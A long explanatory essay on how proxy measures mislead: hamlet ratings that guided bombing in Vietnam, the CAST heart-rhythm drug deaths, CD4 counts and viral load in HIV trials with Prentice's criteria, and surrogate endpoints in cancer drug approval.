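Bombing near hamlets therefore strengthened the insurgency and weakened the government it was meant to protect. The rise in local guerrilla squads can't simply reflect regular troops moving in from elsewhere, because these squads were made up of villagers fighting part-time. The study found little sign that bombing one village made its neighbours safer.

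Their method depends on the hamlets on either side of a threshold being alike in everything except the printed number. They checked that the two groups were similar before the scores came out, and they found no evidence that the military used the scores systematically to allocate ground troops or other resources. During the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them, being just below a threshold had no effect, as one would expect if the printed rating caused the later differences. The estimates apply only to the bombing of populated areas near a threshold, and provide little evidence about strikes on supply routes in the jungle.

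An earlier study by Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas (2011) also found that bombing in September 1969 increased Viet Cong activity over the following months. They used the level of insurgent activity in July and August as their instrument for bombing. Dell and Querubin doubted this method, since a village with many guerrillas in August would probably have many in October even without bombing. The rounding thresholds give a much better reason to believe that bombing caused the increase.

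The two economists also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the Marines' region and the Army's. The Marines put small units into villages and built schools and clinics, while the Army relied more on firepower. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets less on the Marine side, and people there had a higher opinion of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker, because the two services may have differed in other ways.

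Commanders who used a rating to report progress needed it to measure pacification well, and nobody had shown that it did. Dell and Querubin did not need this to estimate the effect of bombing. They needed the Air Force to have acted on the score, and the rounding to have separated hamlets that were otherwise alike. They also needed accurate information about what happened afterwards. Some of that came from the advisers, but in answer to concrete questions about squads and taxes, and public opinion surveys and military records showed similar patterns.

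When bombing made a hamlet less secure, its score fell in the next quarter, and the lower score made further bombing more likely. A commander who looked only at the ratings could easily have concluded that the hamlet was a stubborn enemy stronghold that needed more bombing.

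## Heart-rhythm drugs that raised the death rate

Unlike Pool's team, who had no independent standard for how pacified a hamlet was, doctors who treat heart attacks can count how many of their patients die. But a trial that counts deaths takes years and thousands of patients, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. In the 1980s American cardiologists used a steady heartbeat as a surrogate endpoint, and the drugs they prescribed to steady it killed some patients.

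### Why doctors treated the extra beats

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle by cutting off its blood supply. Many survivors then have premature ventricular beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers and that patients often don't notice. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that abnormal rhythms in these chambers were associated with almost four times the risk of death from heart complications, particularly sudden death. Doctors therefore saw the extra beats as a warning sign, and it seemed obvious that suppressing them would save lives.

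Flecainide reached the American market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them mainly for life-threatening or severely symptomatic rhythms, because they suppressed arrhythmias well. Nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths. The manufacturers marketed them vigorously, and, as Maloney (1989) complained in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, their advertisements played down the risk that the drugs could themselves cause arrhythmias. Doctors soon prescribed them for harmless extra beats too. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

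There had been warnings, one of which the British cardiologist John Hampton described in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library. In 1980 his group gave either lorcainide, a drug of the same class, or a placebo to 95 patients within an hour of their arrival in the coronary care unit. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but nine of the 48 patients on it died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had made no difference to deaths, chance would produce a gap that wide in fewer than two of every 100 such trials. The researchers still attributed the gap to chance, because they had designed the trial to measure arrhythmias and were following a sound rule that any other difference should be treated as a hypothesis for a later trial. Several journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993.

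The same group had already lost interest in beta-blockers, another kind of heart drug, after finding that they had little or no effect on arrhythmias in heart attack patients. Larger trials later showed that beta-blockers reduced deaths in these patients. By judging drugs on their effect on heart rhythm, the group passed over a treatment that worked and studied one that was probably harmful.

A 1988 review that pooled 14 small trials also found no sign of a benefit. It estimated that the odds of early death were about a third higher on antiarrhythmic drugs than on placebo, with an uncertainty range from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase.

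### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987. The institute planned to assign 4,400 patients, according to the registry entry on Veeva, a clinical-trials site. Patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier, had at least six premature ventricular beats an hour on a portable recorder, and had mild symptoms or none.

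Before assigning anyone to a drug or a placebo, the researchers tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, on every patient to see whether it worked. The agency's own summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, explains that patients could enter the main trial only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Of the 2,309 patients who had started by the end of March 1989, 1,727 (75%) had passed this test. The researchers then randomly gave each of them either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. This design favored the theory, because everyone on a drug in the main trial had already shown the response that doctors wanted.

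A safety board that was independent of both the investigators and the manufacturers reviewed the results on 11 April 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death at 2.5 times the placebo group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. The final count, which included some patients and deaths missing from the first, was much the same:

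| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them for ten months. The investigators continued testing only moricizine, but stopped that too in 1991. Patients on it had died at an excessive rate in their first two weeks, and there was little chance of a long-term benefit, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: First CAST ... Then CAST-II*.

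An ordinary cardiologist would have had great difficulty noticing the extra deaths. Among 40 such patients, one would expect about one death in ten months without the drugs and three with them, and a few deaths among heart patients are not surprising. Nonfatal events were no warning sign either, because fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The drug companies' records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs had also shown no sign of the danger.

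Without a placebo group, the drugs could even have looked beneficial. Some patients dropped out before random assignment, mostly because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats or had made them ill. These patients had more extensive heart disease than those who went on, and they died more often than the placebo group. So patients whose extra beats respond to a drug are healthier to begin with, and a doctor who compared them with patients who didn't respond might have credited the drug with a difference that existed before treatment.

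### How many people the drugs killed

Writers often give a national death toll, usually by comparison with the Vietnam War. The comparison goes back to *Deadly Medicine* (1995), in which the journalist Thomas Moore argued that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people. A review of the book, reprinted by the consumer group Social Audit, says total casualties approached those of the war. *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, on the website Testing Treatments, says the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the entire war, citing "one estimate". Freedman wrote in Discover that they killed about 56,000 heart-attack patients a year, but did not explain the basis for the number.

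As a rough check, the trial's extra risk of 4.7 deaths per 100 patients in ten months comes to 5.6 per 100 in a year. At that rate, the 200,000 people on encainide and flecainide would have had about 11,000 extra deaths a year. Many of them had conditions unlike those of the trial's patients, so the true figure could be much lower. The estimate rises to 56,000 if one assumes that a million Americans took some antiarrhythmic drug, which would fit a 20% market share for the newer drugs, and that every drug in the class was as deadly as the two in the trial, which nobody has shown.

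Cardiologists tested Moore's claim against national statistics in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997). They fitted a straight line to the age-adjusted death rate from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991, looked for a rise above that line while sales of the drugs were high, and found none. The rate per 100,000 was 126 in 1985, 114 in 1987 and 110 in 1988, when sales peaked, and 103 in 1990. They concluded that the data easily ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year.

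This is good evidence against the larger figures for the two new drugs, but weaker evidence about antiarrhythmic drugs in general. Anderson and his co-authors also found that total sales of these drugs didn't grow when the new ones arrived, so doctors were mostly switching patients from older drugs. If some of the older drugs were also killing people, the switch might have barely changed the national death rate. The trial shows how dangerous the drugs were for one kind of patient, but nobody has a reliable total of the deaths they caused.

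Freedman also wrote, incorrectly, that patients on the drugs were "one-third as likely to pull through". In the trial, they were two and a half times as likely to die as those on placebo, but 92% of them survived the ten months, compared with 97% of the placebo group.

### How a drug can fix the biomarker and kill the patient

A drug can affect survival through the biomarker, by every other route, or both:

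total effect = (change in the biomarker × effect of that change on deaths) + effect by every other route

Suppose a drug removes every extra beat in 1,000 patients, so a doctor who looks only at heartbeat recordings counts 1,000 successes. If the extra beats would have caused 10 deaths in ten months, removing them saves 10 lives. But if the drug causes 57 deaths in some other way, the total effect is (1 × −10) + 57, or 47 more deaths.

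The total of 47 extra deaths per 1,000 patients matches the trial, in which 77 of every 1,000 died on the drugs and 30 on placebo, but the split between the routes is invented because the trial measured only the total. If the extra beats were just a sign of a damaged heart and had never killed anyone, the drugs would have saved nobody and directly caused all 47 deaths.

The investigators did not know how the drugs had killed people. Later work suggests that the drugs became dangerous when part of the heart ran short of blood again. The review *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes experiments on dogs in which flecainide caused dangerous rhythms at ordinary treatment doses if an artery had just been blocked. In dogs whose hearts had healed after a blockage, the drug caused these rhythms only at a concentration about 20 times higher. The deaths in the trial fit this explanation. Eleven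 patients on the drugs died in shock after a new heart attack, compared with three on placebo, though nonfatal heart attacks were equally common in both groups.

In trials of cholesterol treatments, researchers measured both parts of the formula. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of older treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug, which lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%. About 70 of every 100 deaths were coronary, so the treatments prevented about six deaths and caused about seven, a net increase of 1%. Then a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a newer drug, lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths from all causes by 30%. Evidence that a biomarker is a good guide for one drug is therefore weak evidence that it is a good guide for a different kind of drug, which may have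 other effects.

### Four ways a surrogate can fail

"A correlate does not a surrogate make", Fleming and DeMets wrote. A surrogate has to predict what the treatment does to the outcome, which is much harder than predicting which patients will do badly. They set out four ways in which it can fail:

- The surrogate goes along with the disease but isn't on the path by which the disease does harm. Smokers with stained fingers get more lung cancer, but scrubbing off the stain won't prevent it.
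- The disease does harm by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one that the surrogate reflects. A damaged heart can kill by losing its rhythm or by pumping too weakly, and a drug that only steadies the rhythm leaves the weak pump as it was.
- The treatment works by a route that the surrogate doesn't register. Doctors expected interferon gamma to help children with a rare immune disorder by making their white blood cells better at killing bacteria. Tests of those cells showed no change, but serious infections fell by 70%. The original plan was to keep the placebo group going only long enough to measure the cells, which would have led them to abandon a treatment that worked.
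- The treatment has effects of its own that have nothing to do with the disease. Sodium fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35% in women with osteoporosis. The women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo, apparently because the new bone was brittle.

Fleming and DeMets thought unintended effects were usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate misleads, and the hardest to guard against, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. Even a surrogate on the only path from disease to death can mislead if the treatment changes it too little or too briefly to matter. Statisticians have formal tests for whether a surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect, but regulators still approve some drugs on surrogates that haven't passed them.

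Torcetrapib failed in a similar way nearly two decades after the heart-rhythm drugs. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL by about 72%. It also lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by about 25%. Pfizer tested it in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease, all of whom also took a statin, and stopped the trial in December 2006. By then, 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on the statin alone. The drug raised blood pressure by about five points, which may explain some of the harm. Two later drugs of the same type, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, also raised HDL considerably but did not prevent heart attacks, so raising HDL may do little to prevent them.

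### Objections to counting deaths

Researchers had considered a full trial of heart-rhythm drugs in 1981 and 1982 and decided it was premature, according to a record of the pilot study in CDEK, a drug-research database at Washington University in St. Louis. They reasonably argued that earlier trials had been inconclusive, perhaps because they were too small or had used the wrong drugs, and that another trial with a poor drug would settle nothing. So they first ran a pilot study of 502 patients, divided among four drugs and a placebo. Each group had about 100 patients and would have had perhaps three or four deaths a year if it resembled the placebo group in the later full trial. The pilot could therefore show which drugs suppressed the beats but not whether they saved lives. By the time the full trial began, flecainide was already on the market.

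Placebos also posed an ethical problem for doctors who believed the theory, because giving one meant leaving a known danger sign untreated. In CAST, it meant doing so in patients whose extra beats a drug had just removed. Of the patients who didn't go on to random assignment, about 30% withdrew at their own or their doctor's request with no other reason recorded, so it is unknown how many objected to the placebo. The ethical objection assumes that the drugs worked, which the trial was meant to test and earlier trials gave little reason to believe.

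After the trial stopped, doctors were angry that patients had read the news in the papers before physicians had seen any data. The Ohio State Medical Association considered an emergency resolution against releasing health information this way. Maloney described the agencies' reply that informing doctors first would have taken months and might have led to more deaths. He also asked whether the trial's design could support its conclusions.

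The more lasting complaint is that doctors applied the result too widely, although the investigators had said they did not know whether it held for other kinds of patient. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accepts the finding for people like those in the trial but argues that doctors extended it to inherited heart-muscle disease, thickened hearts and stable coronary disease without direct evidence. Treatment has also changed since the trial, in which few patients had had surgery or other procedures to reopen their arteries. Researchers kept patients with these conditions out of trials of such drugs after CAST, as *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) points out, so there is still little evidence about whether flecainide would harm them.

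## HIV viral load and the test of a good biomarker

When researchers began testing drugs against AIDS in the 1980s, they could get an answer within months by counting deaths. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys CD4 cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response, and patients then die of infections that a healthy body would control. The first placebo-controlled trial of zidovudine (AZT), which blocks an enzyme HIV uses to copy itself, enrolled people who were already seriously ill. Over about four months, 19 of the 137 people on placebo died, compared with one of the 145 on the drug.

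Most infected people feel well for years, though, so researchers needed a surrogate for trials among them. They chose the CD4 count, the number of these cells in a microlitre of blood, which falls as the disease advances. They knew that a surrogate could mislead. Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs*, a trade-press report, reports that the statistician Thomas Fleming cited the trial of heart-rhythm drugs as a warning. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), said that no marker yet correlated with survival in HIV. The CD4 count still emerged as the best indicator.

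### The Concorde trial

Doctors in Britain, Ireland and France set up the Concorde trial to find out whether infected people without symptoms should start zidovudine at once or wait. Between 1988 and 1991 they randomly gave 1,749 people either the drug or a placebo. People on placebo could start zidovudine when they fell ill or, after a change to the rules in October 1989, when their CD4 counts stayed low. The immediate group spent 81% of the time before illness on the drug and the deferred group 16%. After a median of 3.3 years, the Concorde Coordinating Committee (1994) reported in *Concorde* that the drug had raised cell counts without keeping people well:

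| | Immediate (877 people) | Deferred (872 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in CD4 count at three months | +20 | −9 |
| Stopped the capsules because of side effects | 99 | 38 |
| Died | 96 | 76 |
| Developed AIDS or died | 176 | 171 |
| Developed AIDS or a milder HIV-related illness, or died | 267 | 284 |

Chance could hardly explain the gap of about 30 cells, which lasted at least three years, but it could easily explain the differences in illness and death. Eight of the 20 extra deaths in the immediate group were from causes, such as overdoses and accidents, that reviewers who didn't know the patients' treatment thought unlikely to involve HIV or the drug.

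If the investigators had judged the drug by CD4 counts, they would have declared it a success. People on immediate treatment took significantly longer to lose half their CD4 cells, and the committee wrote that an analysis of this kind might have led it to stop the trial early on a false positive result. A European and Australian trial had counted a fall below 350 cells as a bad outcome, and when the committee applied that rule to its own patients, immediate treatment looked much better.

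The CD4 count may also have influenced the clinical results. The committee suspected that doctors diagnosed the milder illnesses more readily in patients with low counts. Since zidovudine kept counts up, its small apparent advantage on those illnesses might have come partly from this difference in diagnosis.

Concorde's results were consistent with those of the shorter American trial that had encouraged early treatment. That trial stopped in 1989, after patients had taken zidovudine for about a year and fallen ill less often. Among the Concorde patients who would have qualified for it, 24 of 505 on immediate treatment and 37 of 509 on deferred treatment became seriously ill or died within 55 weeks. This difference fits a real but short-lived benefit, though it could be due to chance. HIV evolves resistance to a single drug, so such a benefit would probably fade. The committee offered two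 other explanations for the mismatch between CD4 counts and patients' health. Zidovudine may have moved poorly functioning cells into the blood, or the rise in CD4 counts may have been too small to matter.

### Counting the virus

By the mid-1990s laboratories could measure viral load, the number of copies of HIV's genetic material in a millilitre of blood plasma. John Mellors and his colleagues measured it in blood samples from 180 infected men in Pittsburgh who had joined a long-running study in 1984 and 1985. Because the samples were about ten years old, the researchers already knew who had fallen ill. Within five years, according to NIAID's *MACS Study*, 8% of the men with fewer than 4,350 copies had developed AIDS and 5% had died. Among those with more than 36,270 copies, 62% had developed AIDS and 49% had died.

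Viral load also showed differences in risk among patients who looked equally healthy by the older measure, the CD4 count. Of the men who started with more than 500 CD4 cells, half of those with over 10,900 copies of the virus died within six years, compared with 5% of those with fewer.

Treatment trials were still needed to show that lowering the virus would help. The evidence so far had not shown this, just as the danger of extra heartbeats had not shown that suppressing them would help. In a trial of zidovudine in American veterans, researchers measured the virus in 270 patients and found that a fall of at least 75% in the first six months accounted for 59% of the drug's benefit in delaying AIDS. Regulators, companies and academics then pooled trials with more than 5,000 patients on various combinations of drugs, and found that patients whose virus fell further in the first 24 weeks were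 less likely to fall ill or die.

The most persuasive evidence came from protease inhibitors, which block a different enzyme from the one zidovudine attacks. In a trial of 1,156 patients that ended in 1997, everyone took zidovudine and a related drug, and half also took the protease inhibitor indinavir. Adding indinavir suppressed the virus much further. After a median of 38 weeks, 6% of the patients taking indinavir had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. The death rates were 1.4% and 3.1%.

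Fleming and DeMets still had doubts in 1996 because the new drugs lowered viral load greatly, but perhaps only briefly. The FDA largely met this objection by requiring lasting suppression. After reviewing the evidence in 1997, it accepted 48 weeks of viral suppression as grounds for full approval of an HIV drug.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice had already asked what would entitle a measurement to replace the outcome in a trial. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by the conclusions one could draw from it: a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. Statisticians usually restate his conditions as four. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and P(T | Z) means the probability of the outcome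 given the treatment, they are:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Once you know the surrogate, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth and most important condition is that two patients with the same history of CD4 counts must face the same risk, whichever treatment they took. The CD4 count failed this condition in the Concorde trial. Patients treated immediately had higher counts, which predict better health, but they did no better than patients whose treatment was deferred. They must therefore have done worse than deferred patients with the same counts.

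A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice pointed out that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, smoking history could be used to compare how well anti-smoking classes prevent lung cancer, but it would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent the cancer in people who smoke.

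The fourth condition is also very hard to verify, because it requires showing that no effect remains, and a small trial can easily miss one. Other statisticians proposed measuring how much of the benefit the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = (β − βₛ) / β

Here β is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and βₛ is the effect that remains among patients with the same surrogate value. If a drug prevents ten deaths per 100 patients overall, but four per 100 among patients with equal viral loads, the surrogate explains 60% of the benefit. The 59% in the veterans' trial is the same kind of proportion.

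Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, showed why this proportion is unreliable. The estimate is too imprecise to use unless the treatment's effect is at least about four times its standard error. If the drug also does harm by another route, the proportion can fall below zero or exceed one. It is least useful in a trial like Concorde, where the treatment's effect, β, is close to zero, although such a trial is the best evidence that a surrogate misleads.

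### Predicting patients and predicting treatments

A biomarker can be excellent at telling a doctor which patients will die and useless at telling a regulator which drugs will save them. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, measure the two abilities separately. The patient-level correlation asks whether patients with better biomarkers have better outcomes than others on the same treatment. The trial-level correlation asks whether treatments that improve the biomarker more also improve the outcome more, and calculating it takes several trials:

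1. For each trial, subtract the average biomarker change in the control group from the change in the treated group. Call this a.
2. Do the same for the outcome, such as the death rate. Call this b.
3. Plot each trial as one point, with a across and b up, and fit a straight line, giving more weight to larger trials.
4. Calculate R², the share of the variation in b that the line accounts for. Without weights, R² = [Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄)]² / [Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²], where ā and b̄ are the averages across trials.

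R² measures how well the effect on the biomarker predicts the effect on the outcome, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

In this invented example, four drugs each go through a large trial against placebo. In every placebo group, half the patients have a high level of some biomarker. Of the patients with a high level, 30% die, and of those with a low level, 10% die, so 20% die overall.

| Drug | Patients with a high level | Deaths if high | Deaths if low | All deaths | Change from placebo |
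|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 10% | 18% | −2 points |
| B | 30% | 34% | 14% | 20% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 36% | 16% | 20% | 0 |
| D | 10% | 36% | 16% | 18% | −2 points |

In every group, patients with a high level are 20 points more likely to die, so the biomarker is a good guide to a patient's prospects. But drugs B, C and D have side effects that kill between four and six patients in every 100, whatever their biomarker level. Drugs A, B, C and D reduce the share of patients with a high level by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, yet drug D saves no more lives than drug A. Relative to their average of 25, the reductions are −15, −5, 5 and 15. The changes in deaths, relative to their own average, are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The products of these pairs sum to 15 − 5 + 5 − 15 = 0, so the R² between the drugs' effects on the biomarker and their effects on deaths is zero.

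Real biomarkers usually fall somewhere in between, and the CD4 count did. Daniels and Hughes listed results from American AIDS trials, including 21 comparisons between drugs of zidovudine's class or between such a drug and placebo. For each, they gave the difference in CD4 counts at six months and the hazard ratio for AIDS or death over two years, which is the rate of those events on the test treatment divided by the rate on the standard one. Weighting the 21 comparisons by their precision and fitting a line to the logarithms of the hazard ratios gives an R² of about 0.63, which looks respectable, though some comparisons share a control group and so aren't independent. The line predicts that a gap of 30 cells should cut the rate of AIDS or death by about a fifth. In the Concorde trial, that gap lasted three years, and the risk ratio was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.24.

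Individual comparisons could mislead even over two years. In one trial, a daily dose of 500 mg of didanosine raised CD4 counts by 22 cells more than zidovudine did and had a hazard ratio of 0.70. A dose of 750 mg raised them by 16 cells more and had a hazard ratio of 1.20, although chance may explain some of that difference. In *Surrogate markers in HIV disease*, Peto compared 14 trials and likewise found some correlation between CD4 changes and AIDS, particularly in the short-term trials. A trial-level correlation is good evidence only for as long as the trials lasted.

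It also needs many trials. Molenberghs and colleagues had only five trials of schizophrenia drugs, and they warned that a line through five points can give an overly optimistic R². When they grouped the same patients by their 176 investigators instead of by trial, R² was consistently lower.

Viral load did better than the CD4 count but also did not fully meet Prentice's criteria. In 2000 an international group analysed 16 trials of drugs in zidovudine's class, with 13,045 patients, and found that two treatment comparisons with similar effects on the virus could still differ in their effects on AIDS and death. The group considered viral load valuable for predicting patients' outcomes but an imperfect substitute for counting them.

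### Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol

Blood pressure has probably been tested against outcomes more than any other biomarker. In 2009 the epidemiologists Malcolm Law, Joan Morris and Nicholas Wald pooled 147 trials with 464,000 people. Observational studies had suggested that a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) 10 points lower should mean 25% fewer coronary events, such as heart attacks, and 36% fewer strokes. Drugs that lowered it by that much reduced coronary events by 22% and strokes by 41%. The five main classes of drug, which lower blood pressure in different ways, gave results within a few percentage points of one another.

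One of those classes was calcium channel blockers, which Fleming and DeMets had used as a warning in 1996. Doctors were widely prescribing them because they lowered blood pressure, but no completed trial had tested whether they prevented heart attacks in people with hypertension, and one study of patients' records had linked them to more heart attacks. Their doubt was reasonable, and only trials that counted heart attacks and strokes could settle it. In the pooled trials, these drugs prevented strokes slightly better than the others did.

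A drug's effect on blood pressure sometimes overstates or understates its benefit. In a large American trial, doxazosin lowered blood pressure nearly as well as an older diuretic, but about twice as many patients on it developed heart failure, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial in 2000. In people who have recently had a heart attack, beta-blockers prevent more repeat attacks than their effect on blood pressure would predict. Prentice's example of a disappointing result was a trial that treated high-risk men for blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking together. Their risk factors improved more than the comparison group's, but deaths from coronary disease hardly differed between the groups. He suggested that the benefit might take years to appear and might never fully make up for the earlier damage.

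LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, has a similar record. Later trials confirmed the early success of simvastatin. In 2016 researchers pooled 49 trials with 312,175 people. Each one-millimole-per-litre fall in LDL reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 23% with statins, and by 25% when pooled across diets, bowel surgery and other drugs. These treatments differ, but they all make the liver clear more LDL from the blood.

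Treatments that lower LDL in other ways have been less dependable at preventing heart attacks. In a trial of 2,763 women with heart disease, hormone therapy lowered LDL by 11%, but 172 women on hormones had heart attacks or died of heart disease, compared with 176 on placebo. Evacetrapib lowered measured LDL by about 31% and raised HDL, but it did not prevent heart attacks. LDL is therefore a safer guide to drugs that work like statins than to new kinds.

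### Why viral load worked

HIV causes AIDS, so a drug that suppresses the virus acts on the cause of the disease. Nobody had comparable evidence about extra heartbeats. The CD4 count is an intermediate step between the virus and the illness. It reflects damage the virus has already done, and a drug can raise it without stopping the damage for long.

Lower viral load went with better health across different types of drugs, which ruled out many of the ways viral load could have been a bad biomarker. Drugs that attack different enzymes have different side effects. If patients do better on all of them when their viral load falls, a hidden side effect of one drug can't be producing the pattern.

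The disease was also deadly enough to expose an error quickly. Nearly half the Pittsburgh men with the highest viral loads died within five years, and the indinavir trial needed only 38 weeks to show a difference in deaths. High death rates also made side effects matter less. A treatment that prevents 20 deaths per 100 patients is still worth taking if it causes one, but a fatal side effect that rare could cancel the whole benefit of a blood pressure pill for people at low risk.

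The Concorde trial measured the right outcomes, but doctors later applied its result to treatments it had not tested. *When to start antiretroviral treatment*, a history of the controversy, lists the trial as one reason many scientists and activists around 2000 were reluctant to recommend early treatment, even though patients by then took drug combinations that suppressed the virus for years. American guidelines lowered the CD4 count at which treatment should begin from 500 to 350 in 2001 and to 200 in 2003, then raised it, and dropped the threshold in 2013.

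The START trial settled the question with modern drugs. *Effect of immediate initiation of antiretroviral therapy on risk of severe bacterial infections* describes how researchers randomly assigned 4,685 people with CD4 counts above 500 to start treatment at once or to wait, in most cases until their count fell to 350. By 2015, 42 people in the immediate group had died or become seriously ill, compared with 96 in the group that waited.

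Better HIV treatment has made it harder to check how well viral load predicts patients' health. Few patients on modern treatment develop AIDS, and most new drugs suppress the virus about equally well, so viral load can no longer show which of two good drugs is safer over 20 years. In 2008 a large observational study linked abacavir, a drug that controls HIV well, to a higher risk of heart attacks. Researchers still dispute whether abacavir was the cause, and measuring viral load can't settle the question.

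## Cancer and Alzheimer's drugs approved on biomarkers

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, after patients pressed for quicker access to treatment. The rule let HIV drugs onto the market because of their effect on CD4 counts, but 85% of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs (Fortune, 2024). A company can start selling a drug for a serious disease once a trial shows an effect on a surrogate endpoint that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, meaning that patients will live longer or feel and function better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA grants regular approval if that trial verifies the benefit and can withdraw the drug if it doesn't.

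A surrogate doesn't have to meet anything like Prentice's criteria to qualify. The confirmatory trial is meant to make up for that. The rule is therefore a rare case of officials acting on a proxy and scheduling a check of it at the same time. It protects patients only if companies finish the trials promptly and measure the target itself rather than another proxy.

### Tumour response and progression-free survival

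Most accelerated approvals of cancer drugs are based on the response rate, usually defined as the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30% (*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*). Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted to regular ones. The response rate was the main result of the original trial in 86 of them. Solid tumours seldom shrink that much on their own, so researchers can measure a response rate in a small trial without a comparison group. But a response that lasts six weeks counts the same as one that lasts two years.

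Progression-free survival is the time from joining a trial until the cancer grows by a set amount (usually 20%) or spreads to a new place, or the patient dies. Overall survival is the time from joining until death from any cause. Companies prefer to measure progression-free survival because the trials finish sooner and need fewer patients.

Suppose patients on standard treatment go four months before their cancer progresses and then live another 12, and a new drug doubles the first period to eight months but leaves the second unchanged. Overall survival rises from 16 months to 20. The drug roughly halves the rate of progression but cuts the death rate by only about a fifth. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need to record about 65 progressions to have a good chance of detecting the first effect, and about 630 deaths to detect the second. A small trial could easily miss the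 four extra months of life, so a drug may sometimes extend survival even when its trial doesn't show it.

No randomised trial of drug treatment for breast, bowel or the most common kind of lung cancer used progression-free survival as its main measure between 1975 and 1984, but 26% did between 2005 and 2009, according to HemOnc Today's *Quest for clinically meaningful PFS benefit an 'imperfect science'* (2014). Two Canadian oncologists, Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer, asked in *Progression-Free Survival* (2012) whether the measure was "meaningful or simply measurable". Regulators had approved some drugs that delayed progression without lengthening life, and Booth and Eisenhauer suspected that their colleagues had come to regard the delay as worthwhile in itself. This resembles Yankelovich's third step, in which people presume that what they can't easily measure isn't very important.

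Bevacizumab (Avastin) was the best-known example. It received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, after it doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months in a trial. Patients on the drug lived 26.7 months and the others 25.2, a difference that chance could explain. Later trials found shorter delays in progression and no gain in survival, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. Bevacizumab was one of 11 cancer drugs the agency approved between 2005 and 2010 for delaying progression, and HemOnc Today reports that only two of them also lengthened life.

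The measure also has faults, which Booth and other colleagues described in a later article. If doctors scan patients every eight weeks, they may record a progression up to eight weeks late, so a group they scan less often will seem to do better. Burke (2024), in *Should Progression-Free Survival Be the Primary End Point*, thought the most important fault was informative censoring. Suppose 20 of 100 patients on a harsh new drug drop out because of side effects before their first scan. Statisticians usually leave them out from that point and don't count them as failures. If they were also the frailest patients, the remaining 80 will look better than the full hundred would have, making the drug seem more effective than it is.

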